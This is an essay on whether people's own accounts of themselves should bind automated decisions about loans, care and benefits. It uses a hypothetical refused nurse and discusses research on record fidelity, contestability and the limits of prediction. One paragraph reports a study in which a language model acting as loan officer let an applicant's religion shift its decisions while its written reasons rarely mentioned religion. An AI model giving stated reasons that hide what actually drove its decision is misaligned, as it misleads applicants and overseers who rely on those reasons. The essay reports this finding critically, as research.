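# Whether a person's own account of themselves should count in automated decisions about them

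## What does it mean for a person's own account to count?

Banks, employers and public agencies use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview, a benefit or a place in care. The software works from a record, which contains the same kinds of facts about everyone, such as income, age or time in their present job. The decision subject, the person the decision is about, often has more to tell or would put things differently. Her account is what she writes or says about herself for the decision. A mismatch is any difference between the account and the record, whether the account adds something, leaves something out or contradicts an entry. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether an account should constrain the decision at all. Some of the disagreement arises because "count" can refer to several quite different things a decision-maker can do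 with an account.

### From a person to a decision

A bank deciding on a loan, for example, wants to know whether the applicant will repay. It can't observe this in advance, so it collects facts it can observe that correlated with repayment in past loans. *Representation Fidelity* (Elstner and Potthast, 2026) describes this step as a function that maps each person to a list of values, called the record. A classifier then maps the record to a decision. Designers choose once which facts to collect, largely for how well they predict repayment, and the bank builds its forms around them so that every applicant goes through the same procedure.

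Between the record and the decision sits a probability. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, Y = 0 for one who would not, and x for the values of her features. The quantity of interest is

p(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the probability of repayment given those values. The bank picks a threshold τ and lends if p(x) > τ. Where it sets τ depends on how many mistakes of each sort it will put up with. In practice the bank does not know the true probability, and its database may contain errors, so it applies the rule to a model's estimate and to whatever values it happens to hold.

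*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives an example of a refused loan application. The applicant comes from the German Credit Dataset, a set of 1,000 loan applicants' records from the 1970s that researchers often use to test their methods. A language model wrote the refusal letter, which put the applicant's estimated risk of default at 70 percent, above the bank's limit of 25 percent. The reasons in the letter all came from the applicant's record. It listed the length of the loan first and the balance of the checking account second, and added that the applicant's credit history had worked in their favour. By the paper's own scoring, the letter was fully faithful to the model that estimated the risk, with the right values, directions of effect and order of importance.

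Elstner and Potthast sketch a case in which a bank's form includes the question "How long have you been at your current job?" Other things being equal, people who have just changed jobs score lower, and using this feature may be unjustified for them even if it predicts well for everyone else. Suppose the applicant is a nurse with eleven years of unbroken work who moved to a better-paid post at another hospital two months ago. Her record lists "less than one year" under employment. The model puts her probability of repayment at 72 percent, and the threshold is 75. If she had been in the job longer, her probability would have been 80. The bank refuses her application, and she writes a letter explaining the move.

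Nothing in her record is false, so she cannot complain that it contains an error. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision "epistemically correct" if it follows from the true probability given the chosen features, and "normatively correct" if it fits the fact the bank cares about, which is whether this person would repay. If, say, 72 percent of people with exactly her record repay, the refusal is correct given her features. It may still be wrong about her, and a better model trained on the same features would not help, because they leave out her eleven years of work.

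### What a bank can do with her letter

The bank can feed the letter to the model as further input. According to *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026), early research measured features of loan descriptions such as spelling errors, text length and emotional words, and researchers began using pre-trained language models to predict default in 2021. In *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo (2024) used loans from Lending Club, an American platform whose form included the prompt "Tell your story. What is your loan for?" They trained a language model to turn each description into a single risk score, then gave that score to a second model alongside the usual features, including length of employment. In *Extracting narrative data via large language models for loan default prediction*, Xia, Shi and colleagues (2025) did much the same with borrowers'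 narratives from a Chinese lending platform. The nurse's eleven years could affect the decision this way, but she would not learn whether they had, because the language model produces only one number for the whole text.

The number also might not reflect what she meant. *When Words Sweat* (Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein, 2019) analysed loan requests from 2007 and 2008 on Prosper, another American platform. Among the 19,446 requests that were funded, borrowers who wrote about hardship, or explained their situation and why they needed the money, defaulted more often than others with similar finances. Borrowers who itemised their monthly expenses defaulted less often. Pronouns and verb tenses were also somewhat predictive. A model of this kind uses a sentence to predict default from the sorts of borrower who tend to write such sentences, whether or not the sentence is true, so the nurse might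 lower her own score by explaining herself. The pattern comes from one platform nearly twenty years ago, and the study tested what text can predict, not how a bank treated its applicants. But a lender that adopted the method would use her whole letter without responding to anything she said in it.

A language model that reads an entire application and writes out its reasoning seems closer to giving the applicant a reply, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution. The study had seven models act as loan officers and compared their decisions on pairs of synthetic applications that differed in one respect. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, the model's written reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 percent of responses. In one pair,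 where a single sentence about religion made the difference, the reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. The average effect is small, but text can evidently change a decision while the stated reasons concern something else, so fluent reasons don't prove that the model considered what the applicant wrote.

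A bank can also keep the letter away from the model and use it only to check the record. Elstner and Potthast propose this kind of audit and suggest ways to measure the gap between a record and a self-description. If many applicants write about something the form leaves out, the form describes those people poorly, and an auditor can report that. The nurse's letter would show up as a mismatch on employment, but the bank's refusal would stand and she would hear nothing. The audit does not need her letter, since Elstner and Potthast also allow descriptions by study volunteers or third parties. For their own test collection, they had language models write 30,000 loan letters from 1,000 records.

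A simpler check does involve the applicant. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine that Aisha is refused a mortgage because the bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her, perhaps through a clerical error or old data. They propose showing applicants the record, asking them to confirm it, and running the model again on the corrected figures. The applicant's word then becomes an input to the model, but only through an entry that already existed. This would not help the nurse, who would have to confirm that "less than one year" is accurate.

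She probably wants an answer, meaning a reply in which the bank states what it did with each relevant claim in her account, and why. The refusal letter in the German Credit case is an explanation but not an answer, because the bank could have written it before the applicant wrote anything. An answer to the nurse would have to address the eleven years. A loan officer might write that the bank accepts her work history, but that her new contract has a six-month probation period and the bank does not lend to people on probation. That reply would be an answer even if her account never went into the model, nobody audited the form, and the decision stayed the same. It would also tell her what to dispute if, for example, her contract has no probation clause.

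If the officer must reply to the nurse but may never depart from the score, the reply seems to be only a courtesy. A duty to answer has force only if an officer who finds no good reason to reject a claim must then reconsider the refusal. The account then binds the bank unless the bank can justify disregarding it.

### Answering and believing

The bank does not have to take her word in order to answer her. It could ask the old hospital for dates and find that the period was three years, not eleven. It could also find that her claim is true but irrelevant, or tell her that it could not settle the matter.

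Huang and Grote distinguish evidence good enough to start a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision. To start a review, they require only a serious possibility of error, which a letter with dates and the name of a former employer would plausibly show. Overturning the refusal would take proof of the facts and some reason to think they change her chances of repaying. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that she has to give that reason herself, because the bank has no model for every extra fact an applicant might mention.

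A bank can also believe what an applicant says about herself without answering it. Suppose it accepts the eleven years as fact and enters them in an improved model, which returns 74 percent instead of 72. If the bank then sends the same refusal, she has no way of knowing that it believed her.

A common worry is that applicants will write whatever gets them the loan. This is mainly an objection to believing their accounts. It is a weaker objection to answering them, but it still applies because somebody has to read and check the letters. Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to be able to submit extra evidence, but concede that responding to all of it could be expensive and burdensome.

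### Contestability and recourse

Two related terms in the research literature are contestability, the ability to challenge a decision already made and have it reversed if it was wrong, and recourse, the ability to obtain a different decision in future by changing one's circumstances. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish them by what each presumes about the decision. Someone seeking recourse accepts that the bank was right to consider her a poor risk today but presumes she could become a better one, while someone contesting the decision maintains that she was a good risk all along. To obtain recourse, the nurse might be advised to apply again in ten months or ask for a smaller loan. If she contests the decision, she argues that the time she has spent in her present job gives a false picture of her.

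Her letter is of little use for recourse. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, quote Ustun and colleagues' definition of recourse as changing a model's decision "through actionable input variables". Under this definition, the applicant has to change an entry in her record in order to change her score. Her eleven years of past employment are not an input variable in this bank's model, and she cannot change them now.

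Contestability is harder to define. Lyons and colleagues studied 65 submissions to a 2019 Australian government consultation on AI ethics. Some respondents treated contestability as a principle in its own right, and others as a means to accountability or fairness. Most pictured review procedures much like those that already exist for human decisions. Huang and Grote define contestability more narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked.

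On any of these readings, a right to contest is closer to a duty to answer than recourse is, but one can apply without the other. The bank might reverse its refusal without responding to the nurse's letter, so she would have contested successfully but received no answer. She might also send the letter with her application, before there is any decision to contest, and expect the bank to address it then. The European Union's data protection law lists expressing one's point of view separately from contesting the decision.

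### Two places to start from

The main question is whether a person's account of themselves should bind an automated decision at all and, if so, whether it should serve as data, as a check on the record, or as a claim that the decision-maker must answer with reasons. People who disagree about this tend to start from different assumptions.

Some writers, such as Huang and Grote, start from what a person knows about herself. They argue that each decision subject has her own circumstances and is in the best position to understand them. If the bank's form covers only how long the nurse has been in her present job, the bank will not learn from it that her move was a step up. But Huang and Grote also caution that a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own life better than her doctor does, may fail to mention the change that caused it because she doesn't realize it is relevant. Similarly,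 the nurse could know everything about her working life and still fill her letter with irrelevant details.

Others argue that a bank must ask all applicants for the same facts if it is to treat them equally. Individual fairness, a principle that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues set out in 2012, requires a decision-maker to treat similar people similarly. In practice, systems compute similarity from records, so they treat two people with the same entries identically.

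By that measure the nurse is no different from an applicant with the same entries who has drifted through five jobs in five years, and lending to her but not to him looks like favouritism. The argument also has a practical side, because two officers could read the nurse's letter and disagree. The National Australia Bank warned in its submission to the Australian consultation that when a human remakes a contested decision, the result may be biased and hard to reproduce.

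Elstner and Potthast draw the opposite conclusion from the same principle. They stress that Dwork and colleagues meant it to apply to real individuals, who are far fewer than the possible representations, and they hold that no single set of features captures everyone equally well. If so, asking everyone the same questions can itself treat people unequally. The bank could ask every applicant for total years of employment. That would fix the nurse's case, but the next applicant would still have some other fact that the form has no place for.

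## What would make a record a faithful representation of a person?

The nurse's record would describe her better if the bank added a question about total years of employment, but it is unclear when such a record would count as faithful. People who complain about their records appeal to at least four standards. The simplest is truth, which requires every entry to be correct. Completeness requires that nothing relevant to the decision is missing. Validity, a term from the social sciences, requires the entries to measure what the decision-maker thinks they measure. Recognition requires that the person could read the record and recognise herself in it. The nurse's record is true, but it does badly on the other three standards.

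### Using a record to represent someone

A record need not resemble a person as closely as possible to be faithful. Roman Frigg and James Nguyen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016), call it a misconception that a representation has to be a copy. They mention satires by Lewis Carroll and Jorge Luis Borges in which cartographers make a map as large as the country and people abandon it. Resemblance is also not enough to make something a representation. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The trail is not a picture of Churchill, because the ant has never seen him and did not mean to draw him.

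Bas van Fraassen holds that nothing represents anything unless someone uses, makes or takes it to show a thing as being a certain way. The entry "less than one year" makes the nurse look like a risk only because the bank uses it to judge risk. Nobody would complain if her new hospital used the same entry to work out her holiday entitlement.

Mauricio Suárez proposes that, roughly, one thing represents another only if it points to the other and a user can draw specific conclusions about the other from it. Those conclusions need not be true, so a poor record of the nurse is still a record of her. The important question is which wrong conclusions the bank draws from it.

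Frigg and Nguyen's own theory, DEKI, breaks representation into denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. In the loan example, the record denotes the nurse because her name or customer number ties it to her. It exemplifies features such as a short time in the present job, meaning that it has them and draws attention to them. A key translates each feature into a claim about the borrower, as the key on a London Underground map translates colours into train lines. The bank then imputes the claim to the nurse and treats her income as less secure than it would like. The bank's mistake is in the key, which turns a recent job change into a doubt about her income, even though the bank has the right person and the right entry.

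### Truth and completeness

In Huang and Grote's example, the record of Aisha, a mortgage applicant, was false because her bank held the wrong debt-to-income ratio. Such errors are comparatively easy to correct, because a payslip or bank statement will usually show who is right. A true entry can also become false over time, as the nurse's will in ten months. Categories can change too, even when the person stays the same. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) notes that the United States Census split "Asian Pacific Islander" into two categories in 1997, and concludes that institutions may have to collect some labels again.

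Completeness is harder to check, because the record has to be compared with something nobody has written down. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, put this comparison in mathematical form. They define a "construct space" containing people as described by the features a decision-maker would ideally use, with a distance d_P that correctly measures how alike two people are for the task. An observation process g turns each person p into a record g(p) in an "observed space", which has its own distance d̂. Some observed features are noisy versions of the ideal ones, others are mixtures of them, and some ideal features are not recorded at all. For instance, an employer may want to know how well an applicant understands the job but observe only her years of experience in similar jobs.

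The loss shows up as distortion, the smallest number ρ for which

|d_P(p, q) − d̂(g(p), g(q))| ≤ ρ

holds for every pair of people p and q. Take the nurse and the applicant with the same entries who has drifted through five jobs in five years. Their records are identical, so the distance between the records is zero, and ρ must be at least as large as the real difference between the two as borrowers.

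Friedler and colleagues call a procedure fair if people who are close in the construct space receive similar decisions. Under this definition, dissimilar people need not be treated differently, so confusing the nurse with the drifter is not in itself unfair. But it is unfair to treat her differently from a colleague who has the same eleven years of work and stayed at the old hospital. The two are much alike as borrowers, yet the colleague would score 80 percent and get the loan, while the nurse scores 72 and is refused. Friedler and colleagues show that designers can guarantee this kind of fairness only if they assume that the distortion is small ("what you see is what you get"). Nobody can check that assumption directly, because the construct space is unobservable.

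The way a form's questions are designed can also make a record incomplete. Elstner and Potthast describe the form that German authorities use to decide who is eligible for care allowances. It rates how independent a person is in daily activities, such as moving about and personal hygiene, on a four-point scale that is poorly suited to conditions that come and go. Someone with such a condition might walk unaided on the day of the assessment and be unable to get out of bed the following week, so any single rating would be wrong on some days.

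### Measuring the right thing

Many qualities that institutions care about, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness, cannot be observed. Social scientists call them constructs. To measure one, a designer has to assume how it relates to observable facts. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that many harms people attribute to unfair algorithms come from untested assumptions of this kind. Construct validity is the extent to which the resulting figures are meaningful and useful measures of the construct, and they stress that it is always a matter of degree.

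Jacobs and Wallach take one of their examples from a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a British benefits system. The system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that reached her account in a one-month period counted from the date of her claim. A claimant might receive £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, and both payments could fall within the same period. The system would then treat her monthly wage as £2,000 and deny her money she needed. The record of her payments was true and complete, but the total was not a valid measure of her monthly income. Jacobs and Wallach suggest that the developers could have anticipated the problem by moving the start of the period and checking whether the income figure changed.

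Jacobs and Wallach also discuss a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of models used in American health care to select patients for programmes that offer extra help with complex illnesses. Many of these models predict each patient's future costs, on the assumption that patients who cost more need more care. The study found that Black and white patients with comparable past needs had very different past costs because they did not have the same access to care. Only 18 percent of the patients one model selected were Black. Accurate billing records can therefore be a poor guide to who is ill.

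If the bank takes time in the present job as a sign of steady employment, it is using a weak measure for anyone who has just moved to a better post. The bank might reply that it isn't measuring anything and uses the entry only because short tenure has gone along with default in the past. That position is consistent, but it means the bank can tell the nurse only that people with her entries default somewhat more often, not that her employment is unstable. Validity tests might not reveal the problem. Elstner and Potthast (2026) point out in *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* that researchers in this tradition concentrate on groups. A measure could pass all their tests and still misjudge one applicant.

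### Recognising oneself

If the nurse read her record, she would recognise the date she started her job, but probably not recognise herself as the unsettled worker the bank infers from it. Recognition is appealing as a standard partly because it gives people some say in how institutions describe them. *Discipline and Label* (2024) quotes the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman on people at the bottom of the global hierarchy, who resent the identities others have imposed on them but cannot shed them. The paper argues that machine learning helps to entrench such categories. By the standard of recognition, an agency could wrong someone by treating her diagnosis as all she is, even if the diagnosis is correct.

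Recognition is less useful as a test of accuracy. An applicant who is bad with money may not recognise himself in an accurate record, because people don't fully know themselves. A person may also recognise a description of himself but not want an institution to have it. In *Subverting machines, fluctuating identities*, Lu, Kay and McKee (2022) imagine a man called Bob who uses a dating app to meet only other men but puts himself down as heterosexual in a workplace survey because he does not want his colleagues to know. His employer's insurance company then combines staff data with browsing histories to detect employees' sexual orientation, perhaps to treat them fairly.

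The insurer's inference would match Bob's private life, and he would recognise himself in it. His survey answer is false, but it is the description he wants his employer to have. If recognition means that he would accept a record as a description of himself for use at work, he would recognise himself in the false survey answer rather than in the insurer's true inference.

### Whether any record could be enough

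Some writers think that no choice of questions could produce a faithful record. Hildebrandt (2019), in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, argues that human identity is incomputable. She uses the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's distinction between *idem*, what stays the same or similar about a person as seen from outside, and *ipse*, the first-person perspective from which someone sees herself. She also draws on George Herbert Mead, who held that when I describe myself I produce a "me", an object of description, which leaves out the "I" who does the describing; on this view, a record can contain only a "me".

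Hildebrandt claims that there are several ways to compute a person's dealings with other people, each of which yields a different identity, and that people exercise their agency by finding their way among these identities. She does not mean that each person has a small core that cannot be computed while the rest could go into a database.

It is hard to see why this alone should trouble the bank, which does not need the nurse's "I", only to know whether she will repay. Hildebrandt's argument bears more directly on lending when she borrows Hannah Arendt's idea that people can always begin something new, and adds that no algorithm can train on data from the future. The nurse may repay for reasons that no past borrower had. But a human loan officer also has only the past to go on. Hildebrandt wants the people affected by machine learning to take part in designing it, and she does not reject the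 technology itself.

Lu and colleagues think fixed records fail for a different reason. They describe identity as autopoiesis, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in 1972 for networks of processes that keep regenerating themselves, as living cells do. People form identities through their dealings with one another and use them in those dealings, for example to win acceptance or to dominate, and each use can change what the identity means. In a machine learning system, the designers choose categories that are useful to the model, and the people it describes cannot change them, so categories that would otherwise drift become fixed.

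Lu and colleagues accept that a useful model needs some abstraction. They also doubt whether people would benefit from machines that understood them better, because companies build such machines for financial reasons. They suggest that a more fluid representation need not involve more detailed data. These points are reasons to be cautious about trying to repair unfaithful records by asking more questions.

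Their argument is most convincing for categories such as sexuality and race, whose meaning depends heavily on the setting. The nurse's start date is the same whoever asks, but the significance of a recent start date can change. One reason is an effect that the philosopher Ian Hacking called looping. He argued that people react to the categories others put them in and, by reacting, change those categories. Fellows (2023), in *Making Up a Mimic*, illustrates this with homosexuality, once a medical term for a type of deviant. Gay communities protested and paraded, and the term began to shift towards a more neutral description of sexual orientation. In his essay "Making Up People", Hacking added that existing categories also limit what kinds of person it is possible to be.

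Looping could affect loans too. If people learn that the bank marks down anyone with less than a year in their job, careful applicants will put off changing jobs until they have the loan. The entry will then partly measure how much people know about credit scoring. This is a reason to review records and models regularly, but it does not prove that a good record is impossible. The bank could re-estimate its model each year, and applicants can't adapt to its categories without some idea of what they are.

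### Good enough for the task

Defenders of records can answer that a record only has to serve its task. In philosophy of science, *Model Evaluation* (Parker 2020) sets out the view that models should be judged by how adequate they are for a particular purpose, and *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* (Bokulich and Parker 2021) applies a similar standard to data. By that standard, a loan record can leave out the nurse's "I" without being defective, just as a map of the Underground can leave out the streets.

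The answer is a good one, but it means that whether a record is faithful depends on the task. If the bank wants to limit its losses across many thousands of loans, the nurse's record may be adequate. As long as about 72 percent of applicants with her entries repay, the bank can set a sensible threshold without learning about her eleven years. If it wants to know whether she in particular will repay, the same record is a poor guide. The bank could easily design its form to manage total losses and then word its refusals as though it had judged each applicant individually.

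The purpose may also change when data pass from one organisation to another. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good test when the people who produce data are not the people who use them. A lender that buys employment histories from a data broker is in this position, because whoever compiled them may have had tenants or job applicants in mind.

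Somebody also has to decide which facts are relevant to the task, and the bank's own data are of limited help. Elstner and Potthast describe a circular process in which designers evaluate a system using the same features they built it from, so leaving out a relevant characteristic never counts against it. A bank that has never asked anyone for their total years of employment cannot discover from its files that this predicts repayment. They propose that, before choosing the features, designers ask people what is relevant in their own case. Designers could also ask a caseworker or teacher who knows the person. Because rare features give too little data for reliable estimates, the designers would keep only those that enough people mention, which would still leave out an unusual fact about one applicant.

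AI can generate many candidate features, but someone still has to decide which ones to use. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a paper on measurement in economics, warns that researchers who can easily produce many measures are choosing what to measure as well as how to measure it, and that this choice requires theory and knowledge of the setting. A bank could use a language model to list fifty indicators of job stability and still not know whether changing hospitals should count against a nurse.

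Values also affect the choice of which facts to include in a record. According to Lusk and Elliott's *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment* (2022), scientific assessment can make room for values, but arguably only if it includes goals that philosophers have traditionally called non-epistemic, meaning goals that concern something other than knowledge. A lender's goals include speed and low cost, and recording an applicant's time in their current job serves both, because it takes one question to ask and one phone call to confirm. Predictive power alone does not determine which facts are relevant. Pronouns and verb tenses helped predict default in the loan requests that Netzer and colleagues studied, but few borrowers would accept that their grammar is relevant to whether they deserve a loan.

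How much say people should have in decisions about them depends partly on whom the decision-maker acts for. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished depicting people from acting for them. A parliament depicts the population if its members resemble it in traits such as age and occupation, but it acts for the population only if it pursues the people's interests. A record can only depict a person, but an official who uses one to award care has some duty to act for the applicant, whereas a loan officer acts for the bank.

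Pitkin thought a representative may go against the wishes of the people she represents if she can explain why in terms of their interests. A care agency has a fairly similar role, so an applicant who says the form missed her bad weeks can reasonably expect the agency to explain why those weeks don't matter. The nurse needs a different argument, because it isn't the bank's job to look after her interests.

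### Comparing two descriptions

Judging the nurse's record against her letter makes the letter the standard, but the letter is also a description written for a purpose. Elstner and Potthast concede that, for a decision system, a text about a person "is itself just another representation", but they still use self-descriptions as their reference point because ordinary language can convey nuance and context as well as facts. If Hildebrandt is right, the letter offers only another "me". Self-descriptions have measurement errors too. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites by Toma and colleagues, which found that both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by a larger amount.

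Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in science, where the data used to test models are also representations. Gentile (2017), in *The Scope of the Construction of Experience in Empiricist Structuralism*, examines what she calls the "Loss of Reality Objection", which holds that reality would play no role in science if scientists could refer only to mathematical models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen replies that for someone using the data, there is no practical difference between representing the data and representing the thing they came from. A loan officer who has only the record is in much the same position. She has no other information about the nurse, so she cannot say that the model fits the record but misrepresents the nurse.

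Nguyen (2016), in *On the Pragmatic Equivalence between Representing Data and Phenomena*, rejects van Fraassen's argument because the argument assumes that anyone who represents a thing as being a certain way is committed to believing it is that way. People can use a representation without believing it. The officer could work from "less than one year", as the bank requires, while suspecting that it is misleading.

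If neither side has direct access to the person, a mismatch between the letter and the record shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. An auditor cannot assume that the record is at fault, and the bank cannot assume that its form is accurate and the letter is not. Either may still be more reliable on a particular point. The nurse knows why she moved, though she has a motive to present her reasons well, while the bank knows how thousands of borrowers with similar entries have behaved.

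The nurse's old hospital could settle the dates. Its letter would also be a representation, but from someone with no stake in the loan. Social scientists look for similar support when they check a new measure against established ones. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement can give false reassurance if the measures share a flaw. Two crime-risk scores based on arrests will tend to agree whether or not arrests are a good guide to crime. Likewise, a second lender's file on the nurse would not help if that lender had asked her the same questions. No document is likely to settle whether her move showed ambition or restlessness, so she and the bank could only give each other reasons for their views.

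## Do people's accounts contain information that decision systems miss?

The nurse's letter includes her eleven years of unbroken work, which her record leaves out because the bank's form has no place for it. But the bank has a reason to care about such facts only if they help it predict who will repay. Researchers have studied this among schoolchildren, patients, borrowers and people on benefits. The children and patients had nothing to gain from what they said about themselves, so applying those results to real applications requires some caution.

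### How much a large record leaves out

If people's accounts have much to add, even a very detailed record should leave a good deal about their lives unexplained. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest that tested how well such a record predicts what happens to people. The contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, used data from the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes, including the child's average school grades at fifteen, from 12,942 facts about each family. These facts were collected between the child's birth and the age of nine, and covered income, the parents' relationship, teachers' reports and much else.

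For grades, the teams had 2,121 children to learn from. The organisers then scored the predictions on other children, using

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is a child's actual grade average, ŷ the predicted one and ȳ the mean among the children the teams had learned from. Guessing the mean for everyone scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The best entry scored 0.19. Salganik and colleagues report that the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model, and that the size of the errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique.

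The contest is now several years old, and a newer method might do somewhat better. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, explain why better methods can only go so far. They divide the expected squared error of a prediction f(X) into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

The first part is irreducible error, which measures how much outcomes vary among people whose records are identical. The second is learning error, the difference between the model's prediction for those people and their true average outcome. More training data or a better algorithm can reduce only the learning error.

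In the nurse's case, Y is 1 if a borrower repays and 0 if not. If 72 percent of people with the same entries as her repay, the irreducible error for that group is 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.202. If the bank's model estimated 70 percent, the learning error would be 0.02², or 0.0004, so almost all the bank's error about these borrowers would come from treating them as alike.

"Irreducible" is a slightly misleading word, because adding facts to the record can reduce this error. Suppose half the people with the nurse's entries have long, steady careers and repay 84 percent of the time, while the other half repay 60 percent of the time, for an average of 72 percent. If the bank recorded which half each applicant belonged to, the irreducible error would fall only from 0.202 to 0.187. But the nurse, who is in the first half, would now be above the 75 percent threshold and would get her loan. So a fact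 can make little difference to a model's overall accuracy and still change the decision for many of the people it concerns.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to dividing error into fixed reducible and irreducible parts. They argue that research is quickly eliminating some kinds of error, at different speeds, and that a static division hides this. Lundberg and colleagues could accept most of the objection, since they define irreducible error relative to a chosen set of features. The low score in the contest shows that those 12,942 facts left most of the variation in grades unexplained. Other information might have explained more, but the contest doesn't show whether the children and their parents knew it.

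### What the families said

Lundberg and colleagues went back to some of the families to find out what the record had missed. A team of 16 researchers carried out 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families, tracing each young person's life from birth. They chose many children whose grades were much better or much worse than the winning algorithm had predicted, and some whose grades it had predicted well. None of the children had been in the data that trained the algorithm. The main interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, which made it harder to steer the conversation towards a convenient explanation.

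One of the young people was Bella (the names are pseudonyms). Her parents had finished high school, married soon after her birth and held steady jobs, and her mother remembered her as a happy child. After the survey collected its data, Bella's father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella was left effectively without parents, struggled at school and eventually dropped out.

Charles had a less serious setback. He attended an online school and usually worked in the family dining room, where his parents could keep an eye on him. During the term in which the survey measured his grades, he worked in the basement and often played video games. The algorithm had predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, and he reported 1.75. His mother then stopped him from working in the basement, and his grades recovered.

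These two cases support the use of personal accounts less than they seem to. At nine, Bella could have told the researchers everything about herself and still not helped them, because her father had not yet died. Charles could not have warned them about the basement either. Lundberg and colleagues call these consequential intervening events, and nobody can report them before they happen. But if a school were deciding whether to let Bella repeat a year at fifteen, she could explain what had happened, which a record that stopped at nine would not contain.

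Other families described things that somebody could have reported earlier. When Lola was young, her mother was involved in illegal activities that put the family at risk. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that let her enrol in a better school. The survey had not measured this network of helpers. Lola's grade average was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04.

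The survey Hennessey took included the right question but too few possible answers. At nine she described herself as "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. She later told interviewers that her mother ignored her when she needed help, fought with her physically and sometimes threw her out of the house. The algorithm had predicted a grade average of 2.71, but hers was 1.25. It had received the same answer from her as from any other child who ticked that box. A sentence or two in her own words might have distinguished her from them, if she had felt able to write it.

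The interviews took place after the outcomes were known, and it is easy to find a cause for a known result. Some children with a helpful neighbour presumably did badly at school anyway. Lundberg and colleagues say only that "perhaps" an algorithm could have predicted Lola's grades better if it had known about her network. They also sought out children whose outcomes had been badly predicted, so the interviews cannot show how often people know something important that their records lack, but they do show what sort of thing it can be. The interviews are weaker evidence about applicants, who describe themselves before the outcome and have a reason to leave out facts like Hennessey's.

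### Facts that matter for only a few people

Lundberg and colleagues looked for ways to improve the predictions by adding questions, such as the one about helpful neighbours and relatives that Lola's story suggests, but mostly did not find them. In the interviews, they found no small set of extra features that they thought would have helped greatly. This did not surprise them much, since sociologists, psychologists, economists and social work scholars had all advised on the original questions.

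The families often mentioned things that were important and rare. One young man had a mentor from a wealthy family in another state, whom he had met through a programme for urban youth. Another was interested in fitness, and his landlord built a gym in the basement for him. A survey could ask every family whether their landlord has built them a gym, but almost all would answer no.

A rough calculation shows that such a question would barely improve the model's predictions. Suppose one child in 2,000 has a landlord like this, and the landlord raises the child's grade average by a full point. This effect would explain about (1/2,000) × 1², or 0.0005, of the variance in grades. If the standard deviation of grades is 0.7, their total variance is 0.49, so the question would raise R² by about 0.001, from 0.190 to 0.191. Even this small gain assumes the model learns the effect correctly. Among the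 2,121 children in the training data, only about one would have such a landlord, and the model could not separate the landlord's influence from everything else about that child.

Adding many rare facts at once does not solve the problem. In an earlier version of their paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg and colleagues point out that more features reduce irreducible error but can increase learning error, because each combination of answers then describes fewer people. In their example, even if an expert cut the 12,942 features to 1,000 and let the model consider them only singly or in pairs, the model would still have to estimate 500,500 quantities. Collecting more cases would help, but following people for years is expensive, and such surveys rarely cover more than a few thousand people.

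So an account can contain a fact that makes a large difference to one person but is useless as a variable recorded for everyone. A designer who tests whether accounts improve a model's average accuracy could find almost no gain and conclude that people have nothing to add. That conclusion might be quite wrong for the young man with the gym. A fact like his can count only if somebody considers it in his individual case.

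Whoever considers this kind of information has no statistics to go on. A caseworker who reads about Lola's neighbour can sensibly reason that a child who gets to school every morning will probably learn more, but cannot look up how much more, and might easily give a touching story too much weight. There are too few similar cases for a model to learn the effect or for anyone to check the caseworker's judgement.

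The nurse is in a better position than Lola because many applicants with long careers have recently changed jobs, so a bank has enough cases to learn from. Loan repayment may also be easier to predict than grades. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that outcomes may be more predictable over very short periods, or when an earlier value of the outcome is a good guide to the later one. A loan runs for years, but a lender can often see how an applicant repaid earlier debts.

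### Asking everyone to write something

A blank box on a form is also a column in the dataset that everyone can fill in, and each person can write about something different. Lundberg and colleagues ruled out adding a few questions as an easy remedy, but that leaves open whether a page of free text would help.

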